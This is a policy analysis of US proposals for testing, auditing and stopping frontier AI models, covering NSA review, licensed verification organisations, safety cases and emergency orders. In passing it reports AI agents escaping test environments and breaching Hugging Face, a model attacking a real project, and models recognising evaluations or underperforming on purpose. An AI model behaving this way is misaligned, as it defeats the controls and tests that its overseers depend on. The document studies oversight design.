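1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
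3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more.
5. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
6. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy anyway.

The recommendations in the fifth step would in effect be conditions of release. For example, if the NSA found that a model could exploit flaws in the software that runs water pumps, it might recommend offering that ability only to vetted security companies, which could take days to arrange, or retraining the model, which could take weeks. It therefore matters a great deal how a developer can contest a recommendation it thinks is mistaken.

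The sixth step protects developers from an agency that stalls. Under a similar rule in American merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and can usually go ahead if it does nothing for 30 days. But the sixth step also makes the review only as strong as the NSA's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about a different proposal, in which CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. It concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A developer might also use up the time by answering questions slowly, so the regulations should pause the deadline while the NSA is waiting for information.

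### Other ways to arrange the testing

Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models before release, but would not give it power over the release. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 21 July and is separate from his SAFE AI Act. Developers would have to give the NSA's AI security centre a frontier model, its weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Companies that run critical infrastructure could also test the model's effect on their own systems before its public release.

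Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and a new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work out how to measure this. A developer that skipped the access requirement would have seven days to avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. That minimum is small, at less than 1% of a day's sales for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. The fine is also oddly designed, because the daily count depends on whether the developer has obtained the NSA's guidance, and the bill gives the agency no deadline for providing it.

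The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who tests | When | What follows a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Up to 30 days before release, or 60 with an extension | The developer generally has to carry out recommendations |
| Warner's bill | NSA | At least 21 days before release | Voluntary guidance |
| June executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No duty to act |
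| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with outside assessors for larger companies | Results due by release | The developer follows its own framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Regular reviews | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |

If developers run the tests, the engineers who know the model best can start during training and do not have to move the weights. But the company that profits from a release then judges whether it is safe. Outside evaluators reduce that conflict, and Anthropic has offered a team of them desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may notice things that a 30-day review misses. However, they are there at the company's invitation,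 and few of them can see classified information about weapons.

Gottheimer's bill would fill that last gap. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct and useful, a tester needs to know the correct answer, which is sometimes secret. But the NSA's expertise is mainly in codes and computers, so it would need help from other agencies on pathogens and radiological materials.

### What can a test establish?

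One confirmed success shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failure shows only that the testers did not get the model to demonstrate it with the tools and time they had.

If a model fails to break into a practice network in ten separate attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Even 1% may be too high, since a model with that success rate would pass a ten-attempt test nine times out of ten, while an attacker who could try 500 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the practice network resembles the real target, and running more attempts would not correct for a network that doesn't.

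Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. In the British network simulations, models were still improving when they reached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens. A criminal group or a foreign state may use more tokens than that, or build better tools around the model than a reviewer could in a month. A test report should state the tools, time and computing that the testers used, and ideally show whether results were still improving when they stopped. Access to the weights helps because the NSA could retrain a copy of the model and see what a thief might get it to do.

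Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and the *International AI Safety Report* found in 2026 that models had become better at this. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. This matters most when testing what a model tends to do when nobody is watching, and less when testing whether it can write a working attack, unless it performs badly on purpose.

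Some benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly perfect scores. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the British institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. Reviewers can still conclude from a perfect score that a model is dangerous, but not how dangerous it is or whether the next model is more dangerous. New tests take time to build, particularly when human experts need many hours to attempt each task.

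These limits change the purpose of an NSA review. Several frontier models can already do serious hacking, so the agency would spend less time discovering dangerous abilities than checking whether the safeguards around them hold. Testing safeguards has the same limit as testing capabilities, because a tester can prove that a filter fails but not that it will always work. Government testing is still worth requiring because it can find flaws in time to fix them before release. But treating a completed review as a certificate of safety would be a mistake, and Congress could make clear that passing one does not protect a developer in court.

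### A developer with a new model every two months

Suppose a developer finishes a major model every two months and submits each one to the NSA on the day it is ready. In 2027 the first few would reach the public on these dates:

| Model finished | Release after 30 days | Release after 60 days | Next model finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 31 January | 2 March | 1 March |
| 1 March | 31 March | 30 April | 1 May |
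| 1 May | 31 May | 30 June | 1 July |

Under either review, the public would still get a new model every two months, but each one would arrive later. With 60-day reviews, customers would receive each model at about the time the developer finished the next one, and the NSA would always be reviewing one of that company's models.

Any repairs would delay release further. If the NSA took 60 days to review the January model and its recommendations took three weeks to carry out, release would slip to 23 March, and the next model would already have been under review for 22 days. The regulations would also need to specify whether such repairs count as a substantial modification, since a strict reading could restart the process.

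Five companies on this schedule would send the NSA 30 models a year. On average, the agency would have two or three under review at once if each review took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. One substantial update between major models would double those numbers. Google released four frontier models in about six weeks this autumn, so the pace can be even faster. A sensible rule would let the NSA review closely related models together and give small updates a shorter check. Otherwise the agency will miss deadlines, which makes the review meaningless, or rush its reviews of the models that need the most attention.

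Developers could shorten the wait by submitting an unfinished version of a model while they complete their own tests. But the British experience with early versions of Mythos suggests that testing an early version can understate what the released model can do. The NSA could start on an early version if it repeated the most important tests on the final one.

### Delay, secrecy and the risk of abuse

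A delay can also harm safety, because hospitals and software companies that use powerful models to find flaws in their own systems would have to wait with everyone else. Early access for defenders, as in Warner's bill and the June order, would reduce this harm, but it would also give the companies that get a model first a commercial advantage. Ropes & Gray warns that the order's "trusted partners" could become a privileged tier. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners and limiting their early access to defensive work would help.

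A review before release would delay customers' access to a model much more than it would slow American technical progress, which weakens the most common argument against waiting, competition with China. While the NSA examined a model, its developer could keep using it internally and training the next one. The developer would lose sales, possibly to foreign rivals that ignored the rule. Gottheimer says his bill is not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", and its design supports him on this point.

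Foreign developers would have their own reasons to avoid government testing. Ropes & Gray notes that submitting a model to an American signals-intelligence agency may raise security concerns in their home countries. Americans would lose some products if these developers left the American market, and would get the models without any review if the developers published their weights instead.

Classified standards make it hard for a developer to prepare, because it may not know which result will trigger a demand for changes. Only the test questions and the weapons information need to stay secret, so the NSA could publish the general categories, the procedure and a short account of each result. It could also brief a few cleared employees at each developer on the secret details.

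Leaks are a stronger objection. Each extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and the NSA has lost dangerous software before. In 2017 attackers used a leaked NSA hacking tool in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Warner's requirement to hand over the weights therefore carries a serious risk. The NSA could instead run its tests on an isolated system at the developer's site, while keeping the classified questions hidden from the company. This would be slower and limit some experiments, but it is probably the better default. Developers would then hand over weights only when a test requires it.

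The NSA's job includes breaking into foreign computers, so it would have its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. Congress should bar the agency from using submitted models for anything except the review, and give an inspector general the power to check that it complies.

A president could also misuse the review to punish a company or favour a friend. The Fable 5 order makes this a serious worry, and without safeguards, a mandatory review would give officials regular opportunities to repeat what they did then. Release by default offers some protection, because stalling could delay a product by 60 days but not block it. It doesn't prevent unreasonable recommendations, so the law could also require written reasons tied to the listed dangers, a quick appeal to a court and a public record of when each review began and ended. Anthropic's draft goes further by letting only a federal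 judge halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, as Baker Botts explains.

### Is release the right moment?

The July intrusion at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's agent used two models, including an advanced internal prototype, and the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A pre-release review rule would not have required OpenAI to show anyone the prototype before the intrusion. Anthropic's agents also submitted the incomplete visa applications during testing, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test conducted by the British government.

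*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders of the new House caucus cited both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's warning that its models had broken out of test environments. But bills in Congress often apply too late in a model's development. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Act could therefore fail to cover a breach like that one.

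Testing just before release still makes sense for misuse by customers, since it can't begin until they have access to the model. But it is too late for theft of the weights, escape during a test, or sabotage by a model working inside the company, because those risks begin during training and grow as staff give the model more tools and access. A release rule might even make them slightly worse, since a developer waiting 60 days for approval has a strong incentive to use the model internally.

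### Checks before training and internal use

Before a training run, the government has no model to test, but it can check how the developer plans to protect the weights, keep the model inside its environment and decide when to stop training. During training, the developer could test saved versions of the model at set points. Before the developer uses the model more widely within the company, reviewers could examine the model and the systems that monitor it.

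Several proposals would regulate the use of AI to build new models. Amodei's includes risk assessments before training and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards is in place. That bill would need a reliable way to decide which models have this capability, and tests are weakest at showing that a model lacks a capability.

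Another approach is to require a safety case, which OpenAI discussed in a September 2026 statement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them in some countries. The developer must make and defend a specific claim, whereas in an ordinary test an outsider looks for faults.

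For a hacking test that uses an unreleased model, the main claim might be that no agent can reach a computer outside the test. The developer would support this claim with the network's design, the results of its own security staff's attempts to get out, and evidence that monitors detect an escape in time for someone to stop it. It would also have to list its assumptions, such as that the agents cannot communicate with each other, so that an assessor could attack the weakest part of the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents could communicate with each other, and an assessor who tested that assumption might have found the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

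Safety cases suit internal use because they cover the people, computers and procedures around a model. A developer can also sometimes argue that a system is safe even if the model behaves badly, for instance because the model has no outside connection and can do little damage. This argument does not depend on test results from a model that may recognise the test.

But a developer can write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe system. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the plane was safe. AI developers face the same temptation to assume safety, and they have less experience than aircraft makers of how their systems fail and strong commercial pressure to continue. Reviewers of an AI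 safety case would need enough expertise to challenge the argument and enough time to repeat some of the tests.

Congress could require a safety case before a training run above a compute threshold, before a developer gives a new frontier model broad access to its own systems, and before a test that switches off safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities. Requiring one for every experiment would overwhelm those reviewers with paperwork. The developer would update the case when the model, its tools or the monitoring changed substantially, and stop the work if an important assumption proved false.

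## Who should audit the developers, and who should choose the auditor?

A safety case is worth little unless a competent outsider looks for flaws in it. Most American proposals would give that work to private assessors, and most would let the developer hire its own. Assessors could do a compliance audit to check that the developer follows its own safety framework, or an adequacy assessment to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

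Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will question each new model about dangerous pathogens before release, and they spend one afternoon on it. A compliance auditor would confirm that the questioning took place and report that the developer kept its promise. Someone assessing adequacy would ask whether an afternoon is long enough to find anything.

The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to have a yearly compliance audit. Only the very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence. The June discussion draft gave both jobs to one licensed organisation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under the Act, a developer with $4 billion in revenue, just short of the top tier, would have to explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it could decide for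 itself what to ask them.

### The yearly compliance audit

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the first audit would be due a year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer becomes large if that is later. The auditor would need experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but would not need a licence. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The bill does not specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest. It should count as one, because an auditor that hopes to sell the developer other services has a reason to give it a favourable audit.

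The auditor could read unredacted documents, inspect systems and interview staff, though the developer could require the work to be done on its premises and could restrict note-taking. The report would cover whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the strength of its internal controls. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

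The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full audit report. Its audit provisions give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only the redacted report, but its general rule on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Congress should apply the general rule to audit reports.

An annual audit also reviews decisions that staff made months earlier. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December will struggle to learn why a manager approved a release in March if nobody wrote down the reasons. The bill requires developers to keep the audit report, but not a log of such decisions.

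### How the IVO scheme would work

An organisation applying for a licence would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would check that developers fix problems, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

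The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. At a minimum, IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only in its provisions on compliance audits. IVOs need the ban more, because judging adequacy leaves more room for leniency than checking whether a test took place.

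Once hired, an IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would deny the developer a private chance to soften the findings. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplement.

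If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The period starts only when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so a hesitant assessor could spend weeks deciding. The referral does not stop the model, because only the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete, or it lost its independence or neglected its duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. This rule would give IVOs a strong reason to report the weaknesses they find. It may also encourage them to protect their licences by making long lists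 of minor recommendations, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on an IVO to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take on work where one mistake could bring billions of dollars in claims. But the bill protects even a grossly careless IVO, so the threat of losing its licence would be almost the only pressure on it.

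In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, the organisation that promotes IVOs, describes verification as an independent "crash test" of the products. The comparison overstates the bill's requirements, because an IVO would assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards but would not be required to test a model itself. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, more accurately describes the job as judging whether the framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could still refuse a licence to an applicant whose plan included no hands-on testing.

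### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The bill defines a developer's risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to produce $5 billion in benefits over a year, and the worst plausible misuse would kill 20,000 people and destroy $300 billion of property. At $10 million a life, which is somewhat below the figures American agencies commonly use to weigh regulations, the total loss would be $500 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of this catastrophe during the year is below 1%, because 1% of $500 billion is $5 billion.

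The table compares this test with a fixed limit, under which nobody may run a model that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe in a year, whatever the model's benefits.

| Assessor's estimate of the chance | Expected loss | Benefit-against-risk test | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $25 million | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1% | $500 million | Passes | Fails |
| 3% | $15 billion | Fails | Fails |

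Nobody has the data to show which estimate is right. No model has caused a catastrophe of this size, so an assessor must rely on capability tests, the strength of the safeguards and guesses about how many people would attempt an attack. Two competent IVOs could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of 30, as the last two rows do, and one would pass the model while the other failed it. A developer that could choose between them would prefer the one that passed its model.

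A fixed limit depends on the same uncertain probability, but it doesn't require a forecast of benefits, which comes largely from the company that wants to release the model. If the developer predicted $50 billion in benefits, the break-even chance would rise to 10%, and a model with a 3% chance of killing 20,000 people would pass. The benefits would also go mostly to customers and shareholders, while the dead might include people who had never used the model. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or over what period.

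The test also lets a developer skip cheap precautions. A model with the same $5 billion in benefits and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe has an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so it passes. A $10 million filter might cut the chance to 0.05% and reduce the expected loss by $2.25 billion, but read literally, the test doesn't require the developer to install it. British workplace safety law handles this better by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when the activity as a whole is worthwhile.

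The bill's test does have a good argument behind it. A model that speeds up vaccine research or finds flaws in hospital software could save many lives, and a fixed limit would ban it because of an uncertain estimate. Fixed limits work best where engineers have long records of failures, as they do for aircraft parts.

A workable compromise would set fixed limits on things an assessor can observe. For example, the Under Secretary could require that a model give no weapons help to skilled testers who try for a stated number of hours, and that the developer adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes. The bill's test could then apply to what is left. The rules on minimum requirements for assessments seem to let the Under Secretary do this.

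### Who pays the auditor?

Supporters of outside verification often compare AI auditors to accounting firms, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does. Accounting firms can have conflicts of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors of public companies from selling most consulting services to those clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their auditors.

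The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants and changed the rules for about half. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

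Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Bond ratings show a similar effect. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors, while Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too.

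The Gujarat results apply only partly to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. A second team can also re-measure a chimney's emissions to check the first reading, but nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe. However, an IVO's individual tests can be repeated, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. Ordering new assessments for a random sample of reports, perhaps one in five, would copy one of the most useful parts of the experiment.

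The bill would still let each very large developer choose its own IVO from the licensed ones, which is the biggest weakness. The section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report or require it to explain why. American public companies must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, and Congress could easily add a similar rule for IVOs.

The conflict is worse than in accounting because there are so few clients. If there were six very large developers and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its assessment income if one left. An accounting firm with thousands of clients risks much less by displeasing one of them.

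### Other ways to choose an assessor

Representative Trahan's revision would let the government assign evaluators, though the developer could still pay for them. National banks already work this way. Their fees fund most of their federal supervisor's budget, but they don't choose their examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. It argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly too strong, because CAISI and the British institute also test models, though only with the developer's permission.

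Letting the government assign auditors carries the same risk of favouritism as a government review, since officials could send a hostile evaluator to one developer and a lenient one to another. Choosing at random among qualified organisations without conflicts of interest would prevent most of this, as long as the pool is large enough.

The main schemes differ as follows:

| Scheme | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who chooses the assessor? |
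|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, for large developers | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Trahan's revision | Yes | The government could assign evaluators |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | The developer |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, by registered evaluators | Unclear, because the draft is private |
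| Embedded evaluators promised in September | No | The developer |

Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring large frontier developers to get audits. California has instead regulated the auditors, through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

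AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts certain AI audits in California to register with the state from 1 January 2029. A registered auditor may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Congress could copy this last rule, since the FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period for people who move from a developer to its assessor. Such moves are likely to be common because the field has so few experts.

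California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary category of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show suitable expertise, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law gives the work to an existing agency.

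According to Mondaq, an audit may help a California developer reduce its legal liability. That gives developers a reason to get audited but also to look for a lenient auditor, so it matters how strictly the state enforces the independence rules. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

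Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic and OpenAI had promised that month could notice between six-monthly reports that a monitor had been switched off. But people who share an office with engineers for a year may come to see problems as the engineers do. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right of access without requiring them to be permanently on site. Combining the two approaches would work better than either alone. Evaluators would work on site, but the developer could not dismiss them, and they would move to another company every couple of years.

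### What happens after a bad report?

Critics of the June draft complained that an assessor's findings had no clear consequence. The July bill sets out a procedure that only partly addresses this complaint. After an IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted version of the original assessment.

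If the opinion is that the response is inadequate, the bill itself does not require the developer to do more. The penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, refuses it access or misses a filing, but not to one that declines a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. But a developer could argue that the phrase refers to corrections by the IVO, because it appears next to "loss of license".

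A developer that promises 100 hours of outside testing and delivers 80 could be penalised for breaking its framework. But a developer that promises only a single afternoon could carry on without a penalty, even if its IVO calls this dangerously inadequate, as long as it files its reply on time and the risk is not imminent.

Publicity would put some pressure on developers, since customers and insurers might avoid a company whose own assessor had called its precautions inadequate. The bill supports that publicity by letting the Under Secretary review an assessment's redactions when an official considers them too broad. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*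 (2026). Trahan's revision would add corrective orders.

### How many qualified assessors are there?

The FRONTIER Act is not law, so no organisation holds an IVO licence. There is also no official count of how many could qualify. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

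The pool of qualified auditors is probably small. Non-profits such as METR know how to test models but have few staff, while accounting firms have thousands of auditors but little experience of attacking models. The bill allows an IVO to subcontract specialised work as long as it stays responsible for the whole assessment, so an accounting firm could hire virologists or hackers for part of the job. Fathom expects the bill to create a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also push them to offer the easiest assessment, especially while developers choose their own verifiers. Broadband Breakfast reports that Bogen and her colleagues have also warned of capture and "regulatory moats". A demanding licence can keep out weak assessors, but it can also protect the first few licence holders from competition.

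A shortage of IVOs would delay the scheme. Developers must hire an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first such IVO were licensed on 1 April 2028, developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until that October. By then, a developer that finishes a major model every two months would have completed about 13 since the bill became law.

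The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office that would license IVOs. If that office had too few staff to review applications, or if no applicant met its standard, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. Congress could avoid this by requiring CAISI to do the assessments itself from a set date until enough private organisations had qualified.

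## Who should enforce the rules, and when may the government stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act splits enforcement among several officials. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, license assessors and read developers' reports, but could not fine anyone. Penalties would require a lawsuit by the Attorney General, and only the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop releasing or using a model.

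State attorneys general could also sue if they had opted in to receive reports. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause a state's case. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. This would spare a company from fighting the same case in many courts. But a Justice Department that favoured a developer could file a weak suit, settle it cheaply and probably end the state's case as well.

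### Where should the regulator sit?

As introduced, the bill lets the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Secretary could fill the post quickly, which matters because the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists three sets of rules due within 180 days. But nobody outside the executive branch would examine the candidate's ties to AI companies, and an official who owes the job to the Secretary may hesitate to issue a rule the Secretary dislikes. The bill also gives the office no budget and allows fees from large developers only to cover the cost of registering them.

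Trahan's revision would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official. Senators could question the nominee in public about industry ties before voting. Such posts can stay empty for months, so the law should specify who does the job in the meantime.

The June discussion draft would have moved CAISI, the existing testing centre, out of NIST and put it in charge of the transparency and auditing rules. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute, which it lacks, so that a future Secretary could not simply abolish it.

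Text from the House Science Committee would instead keep the centre inside NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. NIST writes standards and does not regulate, and companies may share more with testers who cannot penalise them. Their willingness to share would matter less if developers had a legal duty to give the government access to their models, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't create one.

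Other proposals would create a new body. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who has just won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring. Sanders and Casar want a Cabinet department. A new body would have one job, whereas Commerce also promotes American technology. Congress separated such roles in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

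But a new agency would need time to hire people, and it might not be very independent. A president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at will. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to be harder to control, yet Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025. The best choice for the next few years is probably Trahan's office with CAISI's testers and the June draft's budget, because it would start with people who already know how to examine a model.

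### The case for building capacity early

Bullock argues that Congress should set up a regulator now, before anyone knows exactly what it will have to do, because an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in days or even months. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government will probably have to intervene in complicated ways. The federal government would have to do that work, because the states have far fewer resources and cannot realistically run national security projects.

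A reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still accept this argument. An unnecessary regulator would waste perhaps $100 million a year. But if the government needs a regulator and doesn't have one, officials will improvise with powers that Congress granted for other purposes, as they did with Fable 5 in June.

The argument depends on the assumption that an agency created early will become competent. Bullock concedes that Commerce may not treat the work as a priority under Secretary Lutnick, but he argues that even an ineffective start would leave legal powers in place for a later administration to use. This is plausible, but if Congress displaces state laws at the same time, a dormant federal office would replace state officials who are already investigating developers.

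Bullock was writing about the June draft. His argument counts against the FRONTIER Act's approach of creating the duties first and leaving the funding for later.

### Political control and industry capture

A regulator can become too friendly with the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. The risk is high in AI because there are few developers and few experts, and many of the experts have worked for a developer or hope to.

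Commerce's record on chip exports adds to the worry, because its Secretary would appoint the AI regulator and decide when to stop a model. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. They also cite a *New York Times* account of a smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it followed proper procedure, and the allegation about Lutnick is unproven.

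Officials can also be too harsh on a company the president dislikes. Written reasons, published decisions and access to a judge protect against both favouritism and retaliation, which are easier to hide when officials don't have to explain themselves.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets out the following procedure:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that developing, deploying or internally using a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.
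2. The developer gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary thinks there is no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
3. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lasts no more than 45 days.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
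5. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court rules otherwise.

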